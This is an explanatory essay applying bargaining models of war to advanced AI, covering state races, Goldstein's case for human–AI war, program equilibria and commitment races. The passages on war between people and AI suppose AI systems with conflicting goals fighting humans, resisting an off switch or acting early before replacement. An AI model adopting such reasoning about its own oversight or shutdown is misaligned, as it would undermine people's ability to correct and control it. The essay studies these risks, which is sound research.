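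If war cost A 30 instead of 10, A would be more careful and would demand 90 only if it thought its opponent was more than two-thirds likely to have the high cost.

Asking B what its costs are doesn't help A, because B will say they are low either way. If B's costs are high, it keeps 30 instead of 10 when A believes they are low. Fearon proves that in this kind of bargaining, if announcements don't themselves affect payoffs and A doesn't choose its demand at random, A will demand the same amount whatever B announces, so the risk of war is unchanged.

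B can make its claim more believable by doing something that a bluffer wouldn't do. A country with high costs would gain 20 by bluffing, so it would have to lose at least 20 by sending the signal. Mobilising troops may work because it creates a real danger of war, which a country with low costs fears less. A country may therefore have to make war more likely to prove that it isn't bluffing.

The weeks before the First World War show how hard it is for states to convey their real intentions. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give such a warning whether or not it would fight. Their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Meanwhile, the German chancellor was hiding how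 firmly Germany supported Austria, because revealing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

Countries can also disagree about who would win. With costs of 10 each, the bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent. If A puts its chances at 60 per cent and B puts its own at 65, A will refuse any share below 50 and B will refuse any share below 55.

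Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have convinced them, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

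It is less clear how often private information of this kind leads to war. A rational leader who meets unexpectedly firm resistance should suspect that the enemy is stronger than it looked. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in a crisis, although they often revise their views of how willing the other side is to fight. Perhaps many disagreements about strength come from poor judgement.

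### Power shifts and preventive war

Private information explains some wars poorly. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, although both sides usually have a good idea of what the other can do after a few years of fighting. Powell also argues that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted, whereas in the usual models of private information, full knowledge leads to a deal.

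Powell and Fearon describe commitment problems, in which a settlement would suit every side but at least one side will have a reason to break it. Suppose that A and B have a prize of 100 to share in each of two periods. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 10 per cent chance in the second period. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and war costs each side 10.

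If A attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of getting 200, less the cost of 10, so war is worth 130. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period, B could get 90 − 10 = 80 by fighting, so it will leave A no more than 20. Peace gives A at most 120, so A attacks.

War leaves both sides worse off than a deal would. It is worth 130 to A and 50 to B, although they had 200 to share. If they agreed that A would take the whole first prize and 40 of the second, A would have 140 and B would have 60. But B would have no reason to hand over the 40 when the second period came, and A knows this in advance. Neither side has lied or miscalculated, and they agree about the odds throughout.

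Under Powell's general test, a shift in power causes a war of this kind when the increase in what one side can secure by fighting is larger than what avoiding war now would save. In the example, the amount B can secure rises by 30, from 50 now to 80 later, while avoiding war now would save only 20. A can secure 130 by fighting now and B can secure 80 by fighting later. Together these come to 210, more than the 200 available to divide. If each side lost 20 by fighting, the figures would be 120 and 70, and there would be room for a deal.

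A attacks because it dislikes the peace terms it would otherwise have to accept, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon sees some of this in 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nothing would have held it to the promise once it was stronger. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it would have been enough by itself.

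B might do better by giving up some of its future strength. If A's chance in the second period fell only to 30 per cent, peace could give A up to 140, and B could end up with as much as 70 instead of 50. Similarly, European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals make gains too, which reduced the incentive for preventive war. This works only if the other side can see that the rising power has limited itself.

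An endless arms race can also push countries towards war, because neither side can bind itself to disarm. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, if two very patient countries spend 15 per cent of their combined resources on deterrence every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight.

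Commitment problems and private information can make each other worse. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon considers parties that can withdraw an offer once they learn that the other side would accept it. Accepting a deal then reveals that a party might settle for less, so the two sides may fight for a long time without making serious offers.

### First-strike advantages

A large advantage to striking first can prevent a stable peace even if neither side's strength is changing. In the example with a single prize of 100, if A has a 75 per cent chance of winning when it attacks first and a 45 per cent chance when B does, attacking first is worth 75 − 10 = 65 to A and 55 − 10 = 45 to B. No division of 100 gives A at least 65 and B at least 45, so at least one side will want to attack whatever they agree.

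A smaller first-strike advantage leaves some room for a settlement. If A's chance of winning were 65 per cent when it attacked first and 55 per cent when B did, any share for A between 55 and 65 per cent would keep both sides at peace. That range is half as wide as it was without the advantage.

Repeated dealings don't help if the first strike can destroy its target, since a country that no longer exists can't punish anyone.

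Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon's third cause, which he finds less convincing, is a prize that the parties can't split, such as a throne or a holy site. Two countries can't agree on a share between 50 and 70 if one of them has to get everything. But the parties can often offer payments, or concessions on other issues. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts without a war.

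Powell shows that a suitable lottery is always better than fighting, because it can give each side the same chance of winning as a war would, without the war's losses. Clifton's war simulator, described earlier, amounts to such a lottery, with A winning 60 per cent of the runs.

After the draw, the loser has nothing, but a war would still be worth 30 to B or 50 to A. Clifton and colleagues note, in discussing a holy site, that the loser has no reason to concede unless some commitment binds it to the result. Powell concludes that the problem posed by indivisible prizes is really one of commitment. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

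A simulator also needs accurate information about both armies. Each country would have an incentive to exaggerate its strength when supplying the data, so the simulator can't replace a war until they have solved the problem of private information.

### States racing for advanced AI

Rival states will find each other's AI harder to assess than tanks or missiles. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) points out that a state can estimate the size of a rival's data centres from satellite images, but can't see which algorithms are running inside. This gap in knowledge will grow if developers keep their best models for internal use, although spies could narrow it.

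According to the essay, the commitment problem is more serious. It argues that a country that built superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) on its own would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. No outside power could then hold it to a treaty. Its rivals would face a choice like A's in the two-period example, and their later chances might be close to zero. They might prefer war even if the leading country sincerely promised to share the benefits.

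Fearon is less worried about this. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to let one nuclear power safely disarm another or build a perfect defence. An attacker could not test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons.

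If he is right, the two-period example exaggerates the danger between nuclear powers. Suppose war cost each side 80 instead of 10. Attacking now would be worth only 60 to A, less than the 100 it could receive in the first period alone. Fighting later would be worth only 10 to B, even with a 90 per cent chance of victory.

But leaders act on what they believe about their rivals. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt a preventive attack even if no such strike is possible. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The bargaining model also casts doubt on Kreps's remedy, because a faster race brings a faster shift in power and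 openness would let the losing side anticipate it.

### War between humans and AI systems

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both of Fearon's problems would be especially severe between people and AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025), he considers AGIs that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. They might be one system, many copies or a loose alliance, and they wouldn't need a government. He leaves out systems vastly stronger than people, since bargaining models explain little about a fight in which one side would lose almost nothing.

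Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. A benchmark score doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to an AI system. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones developers tested.

Uncertainty alone doesn't remove the bargaining range. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is either 30 or 90 per cent, and both sides think these equally likely. Both will put it at 60 per cent, and with costs of 10 each they can still settle on any share for the AI between 50 and 70. The danger comes from one side knowing more than the other, or from the two drawing different conclusions.

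Goldstein anticipates this objection, suggesting that AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently and that many people may refuse to see AI as a serious opponent. If people were certain of winning, no settlement would be possible once the AI put its own chance above 20 per cent. Such disagreement is plausible, but Fearon would call it a failure of reasoning, and sharing information might not resolve it.

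Whether an AI would have much private information is harder to judge. If it had found a flaw in the networks that people depend on, it would be in Japan's position in 1904, because proving its strength would let people repair the flaw. But developers can run copies of a system through thousands of tests, which a general can't do with an enemy army. Goldstein recommends better testing as a remedy, but he gives little weight to developers' ability to test AI when he compares it with human adversaries. AI systems might also find ways that states don't have to prove their intentions or bind themselves.

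His argument about power shifts seems stronger. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may increasingly speed up its own development. People would then be in A's position, with a good chance of winning now and a poor one later. Accurate forecasts wouldn't remove the problem, since A attacks because it foresees the shift.

The comparison is imperfect because B's strength grows by itself in the example, while people build each new generation of AI and could decide to stop. Developers would have to stop together, but the race described earlier gives each of them a reason to continue.

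The risk Goldstein describes belongs to a period when neither people nor AI is much stronger than the other. While people are much stronger, they can easily switch off a dangerous system, which hardly counts as a war. Once AI is much stronger, his model no longer applies. The rapid progress that makes the shift in power so large would also shorten the period in between.

It is also unclear who the rising power would be. An AI system that makes a bargain today may soon be replaced by a successor with different goals. In that case, the current system is losing power too and might have its own reason to act early.

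Some bargains would change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, but a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, suggests one might exist. In the model, two countries bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but war becomes possible if a concession shifts those odds suddenly, as handing over a mountain pass might. People could perhaps allow self-improvement in small steps, provided that the AI's abilities didn't jump. An off switch seems more like the mountain pass, because it either works or doesn't.

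Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how far a war would escalate. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. AI systems may have neither, so people would have nothing similar to spare in return. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve a Stag Hunt by talking if coordination were their only problem. People and AI systems could talk too, and Goldstein suggests they might publish a list matching each human city with a computing cluster of similar value.

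These arguments don't give a probability of war. Fearon accepts that private information and the lack of an enforcer are always present in international politics, so they can't by themselves explain why one dispute leads to war and another doesn't. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein gives good reasons to think known causes of war could be unusually strong between people and AI, but they don't show that war would be likely.

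He proposes measuring AI capabilities more accurately, limiting how fast they grow and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they can trade with people. Measuring capabilities without limiting their growth could backfire. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* warns that a country might become more alarmed as it learned more about a rival's progress, and the same could happen between people and AI. People would have a stronger reason to attack while they could still win if tests showed that AI would soon overtake them.

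## Whether AI systems could avoid conflict by inspecting and binding one another

Very capable AI systems might be intelligent enough to avoid war. If a war would destroy things that both sides could have shared, both have reason to look for an alternative, and the more destructive the war would be, the more effort that search is worth. They may also have options that governments lack. Clifton and colleagues, who doubt that capability alone will prevent conflict, describe two. Each system could let the other inspect copies of it until the other understood what the original had committed itself to. The two systems could also build a joint successor, a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

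Either option would have helped countries A and B in the earlier examples. A risked war by demanding 90 because it couldn't tell whether war would cost B 10 or 30. If A could inspect B, it would demand 70 when the cost was 10 and 90 when it was 30, and B would accept both times. In the example with two periods, A attacked because B would have had no reason to hand over 40 later. A joint successor that controlled both countries' resources would hand over the 40, which would leave both better off than a war. Each side would still have to check that the successor would follow the treaty and that the other side hadn't kept an army in reserve.

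An AI system might be able to prove to others that it means what it says, because they could read its code and run copies of it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister had no way to prove his sincerity to the German ambassador.

### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described an extreme form of mutual inspection. Each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

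In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

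Here, a player who changes programs also changes the other program's response, whereas in the ordinary game a player's move can't affect what the other player does. Cooperation therefore doesn't depend on future rounds, which matters for a race whose winner might never face another one.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. Two developers who both want to cooperate could fail because they named a variable differently.

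A more robust program bases its choice on what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains the solution, which uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so *P* will be true. This implication can itself be proved from the programs' code. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and both programs cooperate.

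FairBot is hard to exploit because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will cooperate too. But no general method can determine how every possible program will behave, and proving anything useful about a large neural network may be impossible.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, instead proposes running the other program to see what it does. His program cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates at once, and each program back up the chain then copies that move. If ε is 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Against this program, a player who submits one that always defects gets a payoff of 4 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.15, so it is better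 to cooperate and get 3.

Simulating an opponent works even if nobody can understand its code, but with three or more players, each program has to simulate at least two others, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that their simulations stop together. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that comparing code can.

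Developers may not need to agree on a method in advance. Oesterheld (2022) shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that a FairBot that looks for proofs and one that runs simulations will cooperate with each other.

### How much the programs need to see

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other, because no program can do better than defect against one that always defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated populations of eight simple programs in which higher-earning programs became more common. When the programs had full access to each other's code, every population ended up cooperating fully. Under a different assumption about an unsolved question in logic, about 96 per cent of populations did.

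They then let each program see only a partial signal about its opponent. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent that the signal removed. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a type of opponent it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 80 per cent confident, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at 47 per cent transparency, but every population cooperated fully at 48 per cent. Programs that had to be only 50 per cent confident cooperated from 14 per cent transparency, and those that needed certainty required full transparency.

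If AI systems behave like these programs, a lot of progress on transparency might have no visible effect until a small further step made a large difference. The jump is probably sharper here than in reality, because all eight programs used the same cut-off. A population of both cautious and trusting agents would probably change more gradually.

### Tests with language models

Until recently, programs were bad at reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three ignored it and played randomly. Language models can now do much better, at least with ordinary code. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent cannot interpret the numerical weights of another agent's neural network, so they had language models write strategies as readable programs. They tested the method on tasks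 that mostly required coordination, so the results provide little evidence about agents with conflicting aims.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models probably do better. But nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader, as a rival might if war were at stake.

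In another experiment, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play against each other and could revise them after seeing their opponent's last version. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The experiment is only weak evidence for program equilibrium, because the programs mostly read code at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they soon settled on simple strategies that responded to the opponent's past moves, so much of the cooperation probably came from repeated play.

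Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. In his game, one player reads the other's strategy, then decides whether to split a prize equally or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 applied each of nine strategies in every possible pairing. Sharing only with players who would share in return scored highest, with 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models agreed with nearly all of Claude's 81 decisions.

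These results depend on the model acting as judge. When two players would each share only if the other would, their strategies are consistent with both sharing or both taking. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model because the strategies allow either outcome. A single model also carried out every player's strategy faithfully, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another. Real rivals would need some way to prevent such deception.

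*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had binding devices instead of access to each other's code. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas under several arrangements. The table shows their average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defected and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
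|---|---|
| A single game with no help | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's recent moves | 0.32 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 0.70 |
| A binding contract with payments between agents | 0.80 |

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. They could evidently find good deals and were willing to make them, even though most of them defected almost every time in a single game without contracts or mediators. But the experiment enforced the deals, and two rival AI systems can't count on anyone to do that.

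### What conditional commitments can achieve

A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose terms depend on what others do or have promised. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining. Programs that read each other are one way to make such promises, but a law or a contract could also make them binding.

In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a general result about conditional commitments. As Clifton and colleagues explain it, any efficient outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party more than it could guarantee itself alone. The result assumes that the parties have no private information, can make conditional commitments and can draw lots together. In the dispute over land worth 100, each country could bind itself to accept a 60–40 split if the other did the same, and to fight otherwise. If the land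 were indivisible, they could bind themselves to the result of a lottery.

The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will find it. It also doesn't favour fair agreements. A split of 69 to 31 meets the conditions just as well as one of 60 to 40, and the two countries may bind themselves to different splits.

### Why a party might reveal its strength

Kalai's result leaves out private information, but this omission might not matter if the parties chose to reveal what they know. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes an argument from economics, called unraveling, that they often would. The argument assumes that parties can prove their private information and can't fake the proof.

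Suppose B's cost of war is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30, and the two countries always split equally whatever they think peace would save. B would keep 40 if A knew its cost was 10, 35 if it was 20, and 30 if it was 30. If B reveals nothing, A assumes the average cost of 20 and leaves B with 35. B therefore does better by proving its cost if it is 10, because it then gets 40. Once A expects this, it takes silence to mean a cost of 20 or 30 and leaves B with 32.5, so B will also prove its cost if it is 20. B then stays silent only if its cost is 30, so A can infer the cost from B's silence.

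A secret weakness can stop this process. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country B has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspectors who measured its strength would also find out which. Suppose country A would gain 10 from a surprise attack on the right place and lose 15 from attacking the wrong one. A won't attack if both places are equally likely, but it will if it learns the location. If B would lose 20 in that attack, even the strongest B won't accept inspectors to raise its share from 35 to 40. Refusing inspectors then no longer suggests that B is weak. A has to guess how strong B is, and it may demand so much that a strong B goes to war.

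B could solve the problem by proving its strength without revealing the weak point, but the two may be hard to separate. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which B lets the inspectors in only if A has bound itself to accept the agreed split and not to use what it learns against B.

They prove that with commitments of this kind, every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium even when the parties have private information, as long as each party gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it. The theorem assumes that:

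- the parties can prove their private information and can't fake it;
- each can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the others' commitments, and everyone can see that those commitments are binding;
- they share a trustworthy source of random numbers;
- they start with the same beliefs about how likely each type of opponent is;
- they choose their commitments at the same time.

These are strong assumptions. Shared starting beliefs, for example, leave out much of the disagreement that Goldstein expects between people and AI systems.

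DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that achieves these outcomes approximately, using simulations like Oesterheld's. If it cooperates unconditionally 1 per cent of the time, a cheater can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game. The program prevents simulated opponents from detecting the simulation, because they could otherwise cooperate in it and defect in the real game.

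An AI that shares all its code might reveal its secrets as well as its commitments. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of each AI in a sealed box, where they can read each other completely. The copies report only what the commitments allow, and the box deletes everything if one of them tries to send out more. Each side would still need proof that the code it had inspected was the code in control. Networks trained separately by different developers might also be unable to understand each other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets.

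### Why capable systems might still fight

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that AI systems would manage to inspect and bind one another. One is competitive pressure. An AI may know how to build a more transparent successor but could fall behind its rivals while building it. In the dispute over land worth 100, peace on a 60–40 split is worth 10 more to A than war. If the chance of war is one in four, removing that chance is worth only 2.5 to A. A delay that lowered A's chance of winning by three percentage points would reduce its share of any settlement by about 3, so A would rather stay opaque and risk war. Companies face much the same choice when deciding whether to cut testing short to win a race.

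AI systems might also be able to start a devastating war well before they can inspect another AI's inner workings or design a successor they can trust. During that time, they would be little better than people at solving these problems. AI could shorten this period by helping with verification. Duclaux and colleagues already used a language-model agent to produce some of their proofs about how programs would play, although those programs were tiny compared with a modern AI system.

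Their remaining reason could apply even to far more advanced systems. Finding out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight might require resource-intensive simulations of what it would do in many situations. It might also be impossible to check that the civilisation had revealed everything.

Competitive pressure seems the most worrying of the three, because it could stop systems from using solutions they already have. Competitive pressure and missing abilities might both be temporary, but a war in the meantime could still do permanent damage.

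### When more credibility makes things worse

Clifton and colleagues warn that progress towards credible commitments could do harm, because actors who can make their threats more believable may make more of them. In a hypothetical case, an extortionist can bind itself to carry out a threat unless its target pays 10. Carrying out the threat costs the extortionist 5 and the target 30. Bluffs are common, so the target pays only if it can verify that the threat is binding. The extortionist doesn't know beforehand whether the target will be able to verify this.

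| Chance that the target can verify the threat | Average gain from making the threat | Average loss to both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2, so it makes no threat | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 21 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 |

If the target has a 20 per cent chance of being able to verify a threat, threats aren't worth making, so nobody makes them. At 40 per cent they are just worth making, but the target ignores the 60 per cent it can't verify, and the extortionist carries those out. Perfect verification would prevent this destruction, though the target would have to give in every time.

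Research that raised the chance from 20 to 40 per cent and then stalled would have done harm. Clifton and colleagues say unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports their concern, but they give no details, so it's hard to judge how often partial progress would backfire. They say a small improvement in disclosing private information could also make conflict worse.

Researchers could try to develop only commitment tools that support peace, but this would be hard because a tool that can verify a promise to disarm can probably also verify a promise to attack. Even CliqueBot's cooperation with its copies relies on a threat to defect against every other program.

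## Incompatible commitments and disagreement about what is fair

AI systems that could prove everything they know and bind themselves to any promise might still go to war, because each might commit to a settlement that the other has already ruled out. Clifton and colleagues call this miscoordination. They use the word more broadly than Hammond and colleagues do, since the parties here want different things. Making commitments more credible doesn't remove the problem, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

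### How often the drivers crash

In the Chicken game described earlier, drivers who each swerve half the time crash in 25 per cent of meetings. Neither can gain by changing, because swerving and holding course are then worth the same on average. If the other driver swerves with probability *s*, swerving is worth 3*s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s* and holding course is worth 4*s*, and these are equal when *s* is one-half.

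In this equilibrium, the drivers crash less often when a crash would be worse for them. If a crash gave each driver a payoff of −10, each would swerve 11 times out of 12, and they would crash about once in 144 meetings.

That is reassuring only if each driver judges the other correctly. Suppose, with the original payoffs, that each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to swerve. Each then expects 2.4 from holding course and 2.2 from swerving, so both hold course and crash. With the worse crash, they still collide if each thinks the other is 95 per cent likely to swerve.

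### The race to commit first

A driver can escape this uncertainty by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then does better by swerving, and the driver without a wheel gets 4, twice the average payoff in the equilibrium above. But both drivers have this option, so each has reason to act first, and if they throw out their wheels at the same moment they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could get caught in races like this. His argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in. It will also give in to threats it believes, unless doing so would invite too many more threats.

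The outcome of such a race depends on whether an AI learns of its rival's commitment before making its own, not on which AI commits earlier. Suppose an AI studies its rival's code and finds that the rival will hold course. Its best response is then to swerve and get a payoff of 1. If it had committed without looking, and the rival had studied its code instead, it would have got 4. Extra information is usually harmless, since a decision-maker can ignore it, but here the rival may behave differently because it expects the AI to look.

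AI systems might therefore make their most important commitments when they know least. Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system, weighing the value of further thought against the advantage of committing first, could commit much too soon. All the agents would be better off if they all waited, but each does better by committing a little before the others.

He expects the problem to be worse for AI than for people, because people can rarely bind themselves for life, while an AI might do so by changing its code. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against. However, he isn't certain the problem is a big one.

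The race to commit first is much less appealing if the other driver might refuse to give way. If both drivers would otherwise swerve and get 3 each, throwing out the wheel is worthwhile only if the other driver is more than 75 per cent likely to swerve in response. A few stubborn drivers could therefore protect the rest, as long as nobody can tell who is stubborn.

### Two demands for 60 per cent

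An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more realistic example of how AI systems might clash. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can build a successor that will always demand 60 per cent of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may commit to demanding 60 per cent before either finds out.

Suppose the resource is worth 100 and conflict leaves each AI with 20. An AI can lock in a demand for 60 or ask for only 40. If both ask for 40, they split the remainder equally and get 50 each.

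| Payoff to an AI | Its rival asks for 40 | Its rival locks in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **It asks for 40** | 50 | 40 |
| **It locks in 60** | 60 | 20 |

Locking in 60 is the better choice if the AI thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is less than one-third. If both AIs put that chance at 25 per cent, both lock in 60 and fight.

To avoid this problem, each AI could add an escape clause, demanding 60 unless it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would back down to 40. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival who knows about the clause can exploit it by making a high demand without one. If both AIs include the clause, they get 50 each. If only one does, it gets 40 and the other gets 60, and if neither does, they get 20 each. These are the payoffs in the table, so the AIs face the same game as before, except that they are now choosing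 whether to include the clause.

### When transparency calms the race

Transparency helps most when it reveals commitments before they are final. If an AI can see its rival designing a successor that will never accept less than 60 per cent, it can object or offer a deal. Transparency that reveals only finished commitments may speed up the race to commit first, because a commitment wins concessions only if the other side can see it. An AI that nobody can inspect therefore has less reason to make one.

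The risk of a clash also depends on how quickly each AI can verify the other's commitment. Suppose each AI locks in 60 at a random moment within a ten-day period unless it has already seen the other do so, and verification takes one day. The chance that they lock in less than a day apart, and so clash, is 1 − (1 − 1/10)², or 19 per cent. Cutting verification to half a day would reduce the risk to about 10 per cent if nothing else changed. But faster verification also makes the first AI to commit more likely to get its 60, which could lead both to commit sooner. If they committed within two days instead of ten, the risk would rise to 44 per cent, even with half-day verification.

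Only instant verification would prevent every clash of this kind. Even then, the AIs would race to commit first, and the slower one would have to accept 40. Kokotajlo also thinks that agents whose rivals can follow their reasoning would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

### Two principled ideas of a fair deal

AI systems that want no more than a fair share can clash in the same way. Suppose two AIs can choose between a settlement worth 10 to the first AI and 4 to the second, and one worth 6 to the first and 7 to the second. If they can't agree, both get nothing.

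| Standard of fairness | (10, 4) | (6, 7) | Settlement it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 14 | 13 | (10, 4) |
| Largest product | 40 | 42 | (6, 7) |
| Most for whoever gets less | 4 | 6 | (6, 7) |

If one AI insists on the settlement with the largest sum of their payoffs and another insists on the one with the largest product, they both end up with nothing, although either settlement would have been better for both. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Each standard is impartial in that swapping the parties' names doesn't change what it recommends.

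Both standards have serious arguments behind them. Maximising the sum creates the most total value, but it assumes that the two parties' payoffs are comparable. If the second AI's payoffs were measured in units half as large, the settlements would be (10, 8) and (6, 14). The sum would then favour the second settlement, while the product would favour the same one as before. But if the parties maximise the product, improving the available options can leave one of them worse off.

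A coin toss would settle the dispute if the two AIs' positions were mirror images, because every impartial standard would then accept it. Here the toss is worth 8 to the first AI and 5.5 to the second on average. The second AI judges outcomes by the product of the two payoffs, which is 44 for the toss, so it would welcome the toss. The first AI would still hold out for (10, 4) because it judges by the sum, which is 13.5 for the toss and 14 for (10, 4).

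A much smaller disagreement could be just as destructive. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. If the AIs in the example can draw lots, the Nash solution gives AI A 7.67 and AI B 5.75 on average, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 7.93 and B 5.55. If A insists on 7.93 and B on 5.75, no lottery satisfies both, and they go to war over a difference of about 3 per cent.

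### Experiments with agents that disagree

Stastny and colleagues trained simple learning agents in four games. Two were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other two had several efficient outcomes, and the agents had reason to prefer different ones. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately, as two companies might train negotiators without consulting each other.

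The agents generally still cooperated in the social dilemmas. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse with a new partner that followed the same standard of fairness and much worse with one that followed a different standard.

In one bargaining game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only by arriving together, which produced the largest total but benefited one agent more. Each could also take certain coins alone. An agent that cared about inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take coins alone, but an agent that maximised the total might punish this as cheating.

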